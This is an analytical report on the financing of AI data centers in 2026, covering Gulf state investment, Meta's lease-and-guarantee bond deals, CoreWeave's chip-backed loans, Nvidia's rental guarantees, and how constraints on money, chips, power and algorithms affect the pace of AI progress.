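Gulf governments also want data centers at home, where they can offer land and plentiful energy. The UAE's main project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned computing capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 leads the project, and Khazna, a data center developer that G42 backs, is building the infrastructure. In September 2026, Khazna still planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the total, in the fourth quarter, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

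Humain plans to build more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity in Saudi Arabia and says it is on schedule. In September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors.

| Project | Announced | First steps, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts | 200 megawatts due in the fourth quarter |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 gigawatts | Raising an initial $2.5 billion |
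| Amazon, Saudi AI zone | Up to 50 megawatts | Due by 2028 |

At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the Abu Dhabi campus would cost $220 billion and Humain's plan at least $264 billion. Humain's $2.5 billion would pay for a complete site of only about 0.2 gigawatts, even if lenders added $7 for every $3 it raised. These governments cannot afford to build everything they have announced without foreign money or tenants who bring their own chips.

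Gulf data centers may have more trouble finding tenants than money. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that Gulf funds can build data centers and supply power, but that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers, the sites could end up as expensive buildings with no servers. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to use 1 gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus under the name Stargate UAE. It has since scaled back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries, and the Abu Dhabi project has reportedly dropped the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI says it is still making good progress in the UAE. The campus also needs American chips, which G42 can now buy without US government approval for each purchase.

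### What the war with Iran changed

Gulf funds kept investing when the 2026 war between the United States and Iran put their own region in danger. Fortune (2026) reported that the five biggest Gulf spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster average pace than in the five years before the war. The half-year total of $53.9 billion is weaker evidence because it includes investments made before the war, such as xAI's January round. Global SWF called that total a record, which must mean a record for the first half of a year, since the seven main Gulf funds invested $126 billion in 2025.

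Large deals take months to arrange, so the funds probably decided on some of the spring spending before the war. The war also raised oil prices, which helps exporters that can still ship their oil.

The United States received almost half of the money invested in the first six months of the year and China received 17%, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). American AI companies therefore kept one of their sources of capital. Investments in Gulf data centers faced more direct risks. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them. Iran and the United States exchanged more strikes around the start of September.

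The campus builders nevertheless kept to their plans. Khazna said it had seen no drop in customer demand or confidence, although a developer looking for tenants would be unlikely to say otherwise. Jacopo Piccelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data center operators in the region, said the war had not deterred local investors but foreign ones were divided, with some waiting. Amazon said after the attacks that it would go ahead in Saudi Arabia, but its 50 megawatts are less than 1% of Humain's target.

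Some signs point to tighter budgets. Global SWF reported a "concerning" number of sovereign funds and offices closing around the world to cut costs. IE University found that many funds have been selling older property and utility holdings and buying AI and data center assets. MGX and Humain have turned to outside investors, though MGX planned to do so from the start. The Gulf's AI plans have not visibly shrunk, but they now depend more on investors who have no strategic reason to accept a low return.

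### China's separate state funding

China's government also pays for AI, mostly through channels that don't appear in these figures. Its main sovereign wealth fund, China Investment Corporation, has $1.57 trillion but wasn't among the top ten sovereign funds by number or value of deals between July 2024 and December 2025. IE University recorded only 15 sovereign deals in China in that period, none of them in a very large funding round, but warned that it may have missed domestic deals by state-linked investors.

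In May 2024, China registered the third phase of its national chip fund with ¥344 billion ($47.5 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other state-backed investors. That is nearly as much as MGX raised two years later, but the fund's purpose is to build a domestic chip industry. Chinese companies that get such money depend on Beijing's industrial policy and need to persuade far fewer foreign investors that AI will pay off.

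## How infrastructure investors and lenders fund what they need not believe in

Insurers, pension funds and banks supply much of the outside money for data centers without sharing SoftBank's conviction or a state's strategic aims. They can do this because contracts oblige another company to pay them even if AI falls short of expectations. Their safety depends on which company owes the payments and what it is relying on to make them.

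### The funds that own the buildings

Infrastructure funds buy or build long-lived assets, such as power plants and data centers, for steady income. In October 2025, the BlackRock-led AI Infrastructure Partnership agreed to buy the data center operator Aligned for about $40 billion. The partnership aims to invest $30 billion of equity and up to $100 billion including debt, so lenders would supply up to about 70% of the total.

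Brookfield announced a $100 billion AI infrastructure program the following month, with Nvidia and Kuwait's sovereign fund among its first investors. Kuwait and Nvidia are also partners in Helix, a venture of the investment firm KKR. Blackstone, another investment firm, is co-sponsoring a campus in Michigan that Oracle will rent.

The owners of a data center need more faith in AI than their lenders do, because they still have the building when the lease ends. If the rent over a 15-year lease only just repays the lenders with interest, the owners' whole profit depends on what the site is worth afterward. Even so, owners tend to talk about capital and construction. When Blue Owl's chief executives announced the Hyperion venture with Meta, they praised their firm's ability to "deliver substantial capital at scale" and made no forecast about AI.

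### How Meta financed Hyperion

Hyperion is a campus of about 2 gigawatts in Louisiana, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. Meta and Blue Owl's venture pays about $27 billion for the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for everything except the computers, which would cost about $60 billion more at Epoch AI's prices.

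Meta began by contributing land and unfinished buildings to a venture with Blue Owl's funds. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion, which left Blue Owl with 80% of the venture and Meta with 20% (Meta, 2025).

Much of Blue Owl's share came from lenders. Fortune (2025) reported that a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds to the bond manager PIMCO and others, including more than $3 billion to BlackRock. The Information reported that the total raised, including equity, was nearly $30 billion. Debt therefore made up more than 90% of the money, a much higher share than in the earlier examples.

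Meta will rent the campus from 2029 on leases of only four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Rent for the first four years comes to about $12.3 billion, less than half of what the vehicle borrowed, so it could not repay the bondholders on its own.

Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the venture any shortfall between the campus's value at that time and an agreed threshold. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

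Meta also took on most of the construction risk. The blogger findvalue23 writes in *Study* that Meta must pay full rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, though it gets the money back gradually as credits. Meta also covers any costs above 105% of the budget.

With these promises, S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. They pay 6.58% a year, compared with 5.44% on Meta's own bonds. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million a year. In exchange, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet and gets the right to leave.

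Meta used nearly the same design in July 2026 for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt in El Paso, Texas, this time with BlackRock's funds owning 80%. Meta will again rent for four years at a time, and its guarantee starts at about $13 billion. Fitch expected to rate the bonds AA- and S&P gave them a preliminary A+, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*.

Investors still wanted far more interest on the El Paso bonds than they had accepted from Meta itself. *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (Gambale and Barbuscia, 2026) reported that banks began marketing the bonds at about 2.875 percentage points above US government debt. The previous October, Meta had paid only 0.98 points above government debt on its own 30-year bonds. Some of the gap arose because technology companies had sold so many bonds in the intervening months that investors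 were becoming less willing to buy more.

### Who loses if AI demand disappoints

If Meta keeps renting Hyperion but earns little from AI, Meta's shareholders bear the loss, while the bondholders and Blue Owl still get their rent.

If Meta leaves in 2033, after the first four years, who loses money depends on the guarantee. Suppose the campus is then worth $10 billion, the threshold has fallen to $25 billion and the vehicle still owes $24 billion. Meta pays the venture the $15 billion difference between the threshold and the campus's value. Together with the value of the campus itself, that repays the bondholders in full and leaves $1 billion for the owners, who lose most of their investment.

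Leaving would be expensive for Meta, but staying could cost more, since rent for the other 16 years would be about $49 billion at the initial rate of about $3.1 billion a year. The design therefore gives Meta a realistic way out if it stops believing in AI, and bondholders can accept that because Meta compensates them for it.

The bondholders lose money if Meta cannot pay, if it leaves the site without meeting the conditions of the guarantee, or if the site loses value after the guarantee ends and before the last debt is repaid. Meta's advertising business will probably keep it able to pay, so the bondholders can be indifferent to superintelligence, but Meta's executives cannot, because the company has promised to cover most of the loss.

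### What lenders want from a tenant

In *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on Hyperion, describes how rating agencies judge such deals. When a financially strong hyperscaler rents a whole campus and guarantees the rent, the bonds get about the same rating as the hyperscaler. Other risks, such as late completion, can lower the rating slightly. If the tenant has no credit rating and no hyperscaler fully guarantees the rent from the start, the bonds usually count as junk.

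Lease terms can improve the rating, but not beyond what the credit of the tenant and guarantor justifies. Rating agencies want the first lease term to be long enough to repay the debt, because they give little credit for renewals that the tenant can refuse. Hyperion's four-year leases would be too short without Meta's guarantee. Agencies also object to leases that let the tenant leave at will or stop paying because of a power cut.

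Oracle has a much weaker credit rating but has used leases on a similar scale. In May 2026, the rating agency KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of bonds for the Michigan campus, where Oracle is the only tenant and guarantees the rent. Banks also arranged $38 billion of loans for two other Oracle projects and $18 billion for one in New Mexico.

These lenders depend on Oracle, which depends on its own customers. Many of Oracle's new data centers are meant for OpenAI, which needs fast sales growth and investors such as SoftBank to pay its bills. Oracle has other businesses and would still owe the rent if OpenAI stopped paying. But it has much less cash than Meta to absorb the loss, so Oracle's bondholders have more reason than Meta's to care whether OpenAI succeeds.

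### Why the chips make worse collateral

Lenders prefer buildings as collateral, but a market for chip-backed loans has grown up around CoreWeave, the best known of the "neoclouds" (younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips). For each deal, CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary that holds the chips and the customer's contract. The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's account and repay the loan before CoreWeave gets anything.

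Three loans from 2026 show how much the interest rate depends on the customer. Each rate starts from SOFR, a benchmark for overnight loans in the United States.

| Loan | Amount | Who rents the chips | Interest above SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 points |
| May | $3.1 billion | Two customers with junk ratings | 4.50 points |
| August | $2.6 billion | Various customers, for about three years on average | 5.50 points |

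The March loan was the first of its kind with an investment-grade rating. It relied on Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Part of it has a fixed rate of roughly 5.9%, The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) reports. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that this was only 0.9 percentage points more than Meta's five-year bonds paid (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, 2026). The March loan is the cheapest of the three and the only one that CoreWeave does not guarantee, so lenders evidently cared more about Meta's promise than about CoreWeave's.

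The lenders behind the August loan do need an opinion about AI. The loan lasts about five years, but the customers' contracts average only three, so for the last two years repayment depends on renewals or new customers. CoreWeave (2026) called this a sign of "lender confidence in long-term GPU demand". These lenders charged 3.25 points more than the lenders who could rely on Meta.

CoreWeave's lenders worry mainly that the chips will lose value faster than the company repays the loan. Suppose chips cost 100 and a lender advances 80, which the borrower repays in equal parts over five years. After three years, when the contracts end, the borrower still owes 32. If the chips have lost 25% of their value each year, they are worth 42, which covers the debt. If they have lost 40% a year, they are worth 22, and the lender could lose 10. The lender breaks even if the chips lose about 32% a year.

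Researchers disagree about how quickly chips lose value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that resale prices don't support the common assumption that chips will be useful for five or six years. It adds that a buyer of used chips needs power, cooling and a building, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies that would be trying to sell. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that rents for older chips had recovered in spring 2026 and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

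Both can be right, because the rents come from a shortage and the Princeton argument is about a glut. A lender needs to sell the chips only if the customer has stopped paying. If that happens because demand for AI has fallen, many other lenders will be selling chips at the same time, which will lower the price the lender gets for its collateral.

Lenders protect themselves by requiring borrowers to have more income than they owe in debt payments. According to Nishball and colleagues, lenders usually want at least $1.30 of income for every $1 due, so income can fall by 23% before it no longer covers the payments. Two of CoreWeave's older loans use a ratio of 1.4, which allows a 29% fall.

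Only part of CoreWeave's debt is as carefully designed as these loans. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* that the company's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but only $8 billion of that was in the subsidiaries that hold customer contracts. Most of the rest was unsecured notes, and some was credit from equipment suppliers. Buyers of those notes have to believe in CoreWeave's whole business.

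### How Nvidia and Google guarantee other companies' debts

Few tenants are as creditworthy as Meta, so some neoclouds borrow with a guarantee from a stronger company. Nishball and colleagues found that lenders generally required a contract or guarantee from an investment-grade hyperscaler, usually for five years. But hyperscalers cannot guarantee trillions of dollars of computing, and SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI debt will exceed $7 trillion by 2029.

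Nvidia has therefore begun to guarantee the income from its chips. It typically promises a neocloud that, for six years, it will rent the chips at agreed prices if nobody else will pay more. In return, Nvidia gets a share of any income above those prices.

In SemiAnalysis's example, customers pay $6.75 an hour for a chip in the first year, and Nvidia guarantees the neocloud $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 above the guarantee, or $1.23, which leaves the neocloud with $5.52. If the neocloud finds no customers, Nvidia pays it the $3.68. The guaranteed price falls over time and averages $2.36 over the six years.

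The lender assumes the worst case, in which Nvidia is the only customer, and lends only as much as Nvidia's payments can repay. The neocloud's owners would earn nothing or lose a little in that case, but the lender would get its money back. The lender can therefore finance the chips without knowing who will use them.

Nvidia is now the one betting that AI demand will last. If it guaranteed 100,000 chips at the average price in the example, it could owe about $2.1 billion a year. It would probably owe the most when rents were low, which is also when customers would be buying fewer new chips, so its shareholders would bear both losses at once.

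Google guarantees rent instead of chip income. In 2025, it agreed to guarantee up to $3.2 billion that Fluidstack, a small cloud company, owed to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that was building data centers. In return, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares. If Fluidstack failed, Google might be able to use the space itself, so it risks less than a guarantor that doesn't need data centers.

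Investors seem to slightly prefer a hyperscaler to be the tenant rather than the guarantor. Clifford Chance compares two similar projects whose developer sold bonds about six weeks apart. A hyperscaler rents Beacon Point, in Texas, directly. At River Bend, in Louisiana, a hyperscaler guarantees the rent of a tenant with no credit rating. Investors accepted an interest rate about 0.2 percentage points lower on the Beacon Point bonds. The timing and construction terms also differed, so the guarantee may explain only some of the gap.

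Guarantees also make lenders less diversified than they appear. Someone who buys Hyperion bonds, El Paso bonds and a piece of CoreWeave's March loan has lent to three borrowers in different places, but all three depend on Meta.

### Ordinary supplier credit or artificial demand

Nvidia also buys shares in companies that buy its chips, and it put $2 billion into CoreWeave in 2026. Critics of such circular deals say a supplier can make demand look stronger than it is by giving customers the money to buy its products.

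The defense of the guarantees is that suppliers of expensive equipment often help customers pay for it. They know the equipment better than a bank does, and they can profit from customers that banks wrongly turn away. Nishball and colleagues also think Nvidia wants more small customers because the hyperscalers, its biggest buyers, are designing rival chips. That would be a good commercial reason for the guarantees even if AI demand is healthy.

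Nvidia's $2 billion equity investment is only about 5% of the $37 billion to $39 billion that CoreWeave plans to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. But if loans cover 70% of the cost of purchases, that equity can support $6.7 billion of them, about 18% of CoreWeave's planned spending.

In mid-2026, customers would have rented the chips at a profitable price without Nvidia's help. Neoclouds were so short of capacity that some asked customers to pay for the whole contract in advance. SemiAnalysis estimates that a neocloud renting to short-term customers would earn 41% a year without Nvidia's guarantee and 25% with it, so a company that could borrow without the guarantee would have no reason to accept it. This suggests that Nvidia was compensating for lenders' caution more than for a lack of customers.

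SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to lenders in this market, so it is not neutral. A customer who pays in advance may also be spending investors' money rather than its own revenue. If a frontier developer raises money from Nvidia and rents Nvidia chips from a company that Nvidia guarantees, the rent is weak evidence of what the public will pay for AI. Telecom equipment makers similarly lent money to their customers around 2000, and many of those customers failed.

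### Why Moody's and S&P disagree about Hyperion

Rating agencies, which affect how cheaply hyperscalers can borrow, disagree about Meta's guarantee. Under US accounting rules, a company can leave lease renewals out of its debts until they are "reasonably certain", and can leave out a guarantee until payment is "probable". Meta's four-year leases and its guarantee therefore add much less to its reported debts than a 20-year lease would.

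When S&P calculated Meta's debt, it gave Meta's guarantee a value of zero, because an appraiser thought the data center campus was worth far more than the amount guaranteed. Yet the guarantee was one of the reasons for the bonds' high rating. Both judgments can be right if Meta is able to pay but will probably never have to. But the appraisal depends on how much people will pay for computing in the future, so S&P's calculation of Meta's debt depends on continued demand for AI.

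Moody's was more critical in February 2026, warning of a "material" deterioration in the credit of companies that use such leases, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Hyperscalers had doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, and more than two thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets. A Moody's analyst said the accounting for Hyperion was out of line with "the expected economics of this transaction". Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounting but called the decision especially challenging.

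When Moody's rates a company, it can add the missing amounts to the company's debt. That would matter little to Meta or Microsoft, which have low debt, but it would matter more to Oracle, which was only two notches above junk.

### How lending changed in the autumn of 2026

Lenders to weaker borrowers became stricter before AI shares plunged in November. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, had to make big concessions to sell $2.3 billion of bonds, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. It sold them for 98.5 cents on the dollar, paid 7.875% interest and agreed to repay some of the debt early. All four junk bonds issued for data centers since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before that. Having Meta as the eventual user was no longer enough to reassure investors, who worried that inexperienced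 developers might not finish on time.

Oracle's data center in New Mexico was short of power, and Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside its control excuse it from some of its obligations. People familiar with the project's $18 billion loan said that Oracle would have to pay rent even if the power never came. But one banker expected some banks to ask for stronger protection in future deals.

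CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell the most. The company sold them in June at 9.675% interest, and by mid-October their price had dropped so far that a buyer could earn about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Such rates can make new data centers unprofitable. In SemiAnalysis's model, raising a neocloud's borrowing cost from 5.6% to 10% cuts its pretax profit from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%. If profit kept falling at the same pace, it would reach zero at a borrowing cost of about 12.5%.

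The fall in share prices on November 5 made lenders cautious about stronger borrowers too. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported four days later that some lenders were reluctant to finance even deals guaranteed by Google or Anthropic. They were testing whether projects could survive a recession and checking when large tenants could cancel. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections also worried them, because it made stricter oversight of data centers more likely.

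Many lenders had also lent as much to AI as they wanted to. A bank that has no doubts about Google may still refuse another loan guaranteed by Google if it already holds several, because Google's failure would hurt all of them at once. Guarantees let lenders avoid judging AI, but they count toward each lender's limits on exposure to a few large companies. These limits will matter more as hyperscalers borrow more. Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow $420 billion in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026.

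Borrowers with good contracts could still get money. The neocloud Nebius dropped a plan to sell junk bonds in October but got a $3.5 billion secured loan arranged by Citigroup. CoreWeave said in November that it would sell no more unsecured debt through 2027 at current rates. It was instead preparing a loan backed by customer contracts, with an expected yield of 7% to 7.5%, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

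CoreWeave also expected to collect about $9 billion in advance payments from customers over the next three months. It needs the cash because in the third quarter it earned $207 million from operations and owed $846 million in interest, and its debt repayments due in 2027 had grown in three months from $6.2 billion to $11 billion. Customers who pay in advance take over part of the lenders' risk, because they may lose their money if CoreWeave fails before it delivers the computing.

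## Whether money, chips, power or algorithms set the pace

Caution spread among lenders in autumn 2026, but it could slow frontier AI only where builders were short of money, as many neoclouds were. Hyperscalers seemed to have more trouble getting power and permits than money, and frontier developers were making much of their progress through better algorithms, which don't depend directly on new data centers.

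### Why more money may not mean more data centers

A data center needs money, chips, electricity and permission to build. The binding constraint is the input that runs out first, since more of the others would not help. If an industry has money for ten sites, chips for eight and power for five, it opens five. If investors become more excited and offer money for fifteen, it still opens five, and the extra money mostly raises the price of land and power. If they lose interest and offer money for only seven, it also opens five. Investors' doubts slow construction only when they leave the industry with money for fewer than five sites.

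Money can loosen the other constraints. A developer can build its own power plant, and a chipmaker with enough orders can expand its factories. These projects take several years, so growing belief in superintelligence may raise prices long before it adds much capacity.

The constraint can also differ between companies. A hyperscaler with plenty of cash may be waiting for a grid connection while a neocloud with a connected site cannot get a loan.

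### What was scarce in late 2026

The supply of AI chips is growing quickly, but more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, it had grown about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia starts selling its next chips, called Rubin.

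Customers wanted more computing than they could get. A week after AI shares plunged in November, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reported that companies renting out chips had customers lined up for years, even though analysts were cutting their spending forecasts. The shortage could come from too few chips or too few powered buildings to put them in.

A shortage of memory can also limit the supply of AI processors. Each processor needs fast memory chips beside it, and only a few companies make them. If those memory makers have already sold all they can produce, extra orders for processors do little to increase supply.

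Power problems have delayed some of the largest projects. iNews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says problems with power and permits held up some Stargate sites. Builders that cannot get enough grid power may buy gas turbines instead, but SoftBank's charge for power equipment shows that one buyer can have too many turbines while others are still looking for them.

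Local opposition became a serious obstacle during 2026. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers canceled or delayed US projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter. By August, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had acted to restrict new data centers, according to 金融界's *多达一半的数据中心项目面临延期或取消* (2026). Ben Dell, who runs an energy investment firm, said up to half of proposed US data centers could be delayed or canceled.

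Counts of troubled projects vary widely. The Financial Times report found at least 47 large US projects that were delayed, withdrawn or denied approval in 2026. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted at least 120 obstructed or delayed in the first half of the year, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*. These numbers overstate the computing capacity lost, because a delayed site may still open and a developer may propose several sites when it needs only one.

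Local opposition can also make financing harder to get. Melissa Kalka, a lawyer who advises on data center deals, said lenders, customers and sponsors were all paying attention to how local communities felt. A lender may refuse a loan because it doubts a site will get its permits, even if it is confident about AI.

Money was scarcest for the neoclouds. CoreWeave, one of them, had about $50 billion of debt when its bond yields jumped in October, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cites. A neocloud in that position could be unable to afford another data center even with customers waiting.

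### How long a cut in chip spending would delay progress

Suppose spending on new chips suddenly halved and then grew again at a pace that kept new capacity growing 2.5-fold a year. Every later level of new capacity would arrive late by the time it takes capacity to double:

delay in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log (yearly growth)

With growth of 2.5-fold a year, the delay is about nine months. Total capacity would fall behind more slowly, because the chips already in use would keep running. If total capacity had also been growing 2.5-fold a year, the cut would leave it 30% lower after one year and 42% lower after two. Epoch AI found that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year it measured.

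Better algorithms would shorten the delay by reducing the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Epoch AI notes that algorithmic progress includes improvements in training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

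Effective computing is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each year new computing grows 2.5-fold and efficiency grows sixfold, effective computing grows 15-fold. Halving the number of chips would then delay this growth by only about three months.

A lasting slowdown in spending would hold back computing growth more than a single cut would. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year while new computing has grown 2.5-fold a year, which suggests that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. Read reports in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that UBS, a Swiss bank, forecast in July that hyperscalers' spending would grow 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028. If spending on chips grew 6% every year and a dollar kept buying more computing at the same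 pace, new capacity would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

The table gives the delay in reaching a level of effective computing that would otherwise have arrived in two years.

| | If algorithms still improve sixfold a year | If algorithmic progress has to wait for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Spending halves once, then grows as before | 3 months | 9 months |
| Spending grows only 6% a year | About 5 months | About 2 years |

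The first column assumes that researchers can improve algorithms just as quickly with fewer chips, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. The second assumes that each algorithmic advance takes a fixed amount of computing to discover, so a chip shortage delays algorithms as much as it delays computing. The delays in the bottom row would keep growing as long as the slowdown lasted.

### How much computing research needs

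In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how his company's models had improved. He says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in one training run.

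But he also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. A developer can therefore use modest computing for each finished model and still need huge amounts to work out how to build it.

Anthropic has an interest in this debate, because it wants laws to cover models trained with a tenth of the computing that current US thresholds require. The figure also covers only most of its models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ calculations.

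Other evidence also suggests that algorithms contribute more than chips. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80% for algorithms' share of progress, compared with 66% in the calculation above, measured on a logarithmic scale.

OpenAI's data suggest that progress can speed up without faster growth in the world's supply of chips. The data track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. New computing capacity showed no such acceleration. But OpenAI may have used more of its chips for each model, and improvement in its models' overall test scores has not sped up as much.

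A chip shortage would slow algorithmic research less if researchers could test ideas on small models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that half of the past advances it examined would have been possible even if nobody could use more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. It concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

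*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that algorithmic advances that depend on large amounts of computing often bring the biggest gains. Some help little in small models and become useful only as computing increases, so a researcher with a few chips might wrongly discard them. Josephson considers this dependence on computing a central issue in the debate over whether AI could improve itself very quickly through better software alone.

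Research may come to depend more on chips as AI does more of the work, because AI researchers themselves run on chips. If developers had fewer chips, they could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

Outsiders can only partly check how large this effect is. When the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

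Halving chip spending would probably delay progress by more than three months, because research needs computing, but by less than nine, because some useful ideas need very little computing.

### What the fall in AI shares changed

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it almost 12% below its October record. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the chip designer AMD lost 17%, CoreWeave almost 10% and Nvidia 9%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost 2% to 4%.

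Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to curb data centers. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that investors were worried about construction delays, the returns on AI spending, and smaller companies' ability to raise money after interest rates rose in late summer.

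Share prices therefore fell partly because investors expected construction to slow, and not necessarily because they had lost faith in superintelligence. This explanation fits the larger losses among chipmakers, which depend on new construction, than among hyperscalers, which already own a great deal of computing capacity. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, argued that a slowdown would make hyperscalers' existing capacity more valuable, according to 智通财经's *数据中心“减速”反成利好* (2026). But hyperscalers also have other businesses, so their smaller losses are weak evidence for this explanation.

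Many projects were in trouble before share prices fell. Dell gave his warning in August, and the Financial Times published its count of 47 in October. Christian (2026) also wrote in October, in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, that a huge number of projects were falling through. CoreWeave's shares dropped almost 24% in one week that month, and SoftBank's data center company, SB Energy, was among the companies that postponed stock market listings.

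After the fall, analysts expected less construction, mostly from 2028 onward. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten around 30% of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028. Ives expected developers to drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned there, and thought approval could take much longer for up to 20%. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Ives now expected growth in spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still thought spending would easily exceed $1 trillion in 2027, at least 29% more than the $777 billion expected for 2026.

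Even a 30% loss would have a limited effect on the pace of AI. If all new capacity worldwide were cut by that much, the formula implies that computing would be delayed by just under five months, and effective computing by less than two months if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. The delay would be shorter if only American sites were affected or if companies built elsewhere.

The day before the sell-off, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States would be harder and that every hyperscaler was considering whether it needed to build abroad. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data center projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, three of its smaller suppliers.

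In December, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for neoclouds' capital spending over 2027–2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. It lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by only 2%, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). Bloomberg blamed infrastructure limits, worse financing conditions and growing doubts about the expansion. The cut to the neocloud forecast averages about $130 billion a year, or a sixth of what hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026.

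### Effects on training, users and competition

A shortage of money would probably not stop the leading developers from training new models. By June 2025, the largest AI data center had computing power equal to 300,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of its theoretical capacity, it could perform 10²⁶ calculations in about ten days. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

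Leading developers can also get more computing by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half. A developer with enough money could therefore keep adding computing for a while even if the world's supply stopped growing. Even then, investors' beliefs would help determine which developer could outbid the rest.

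Developers can also choose to slow down. On November 30, Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety research. That is about half the three-month delay from halving the world's spending on chips.

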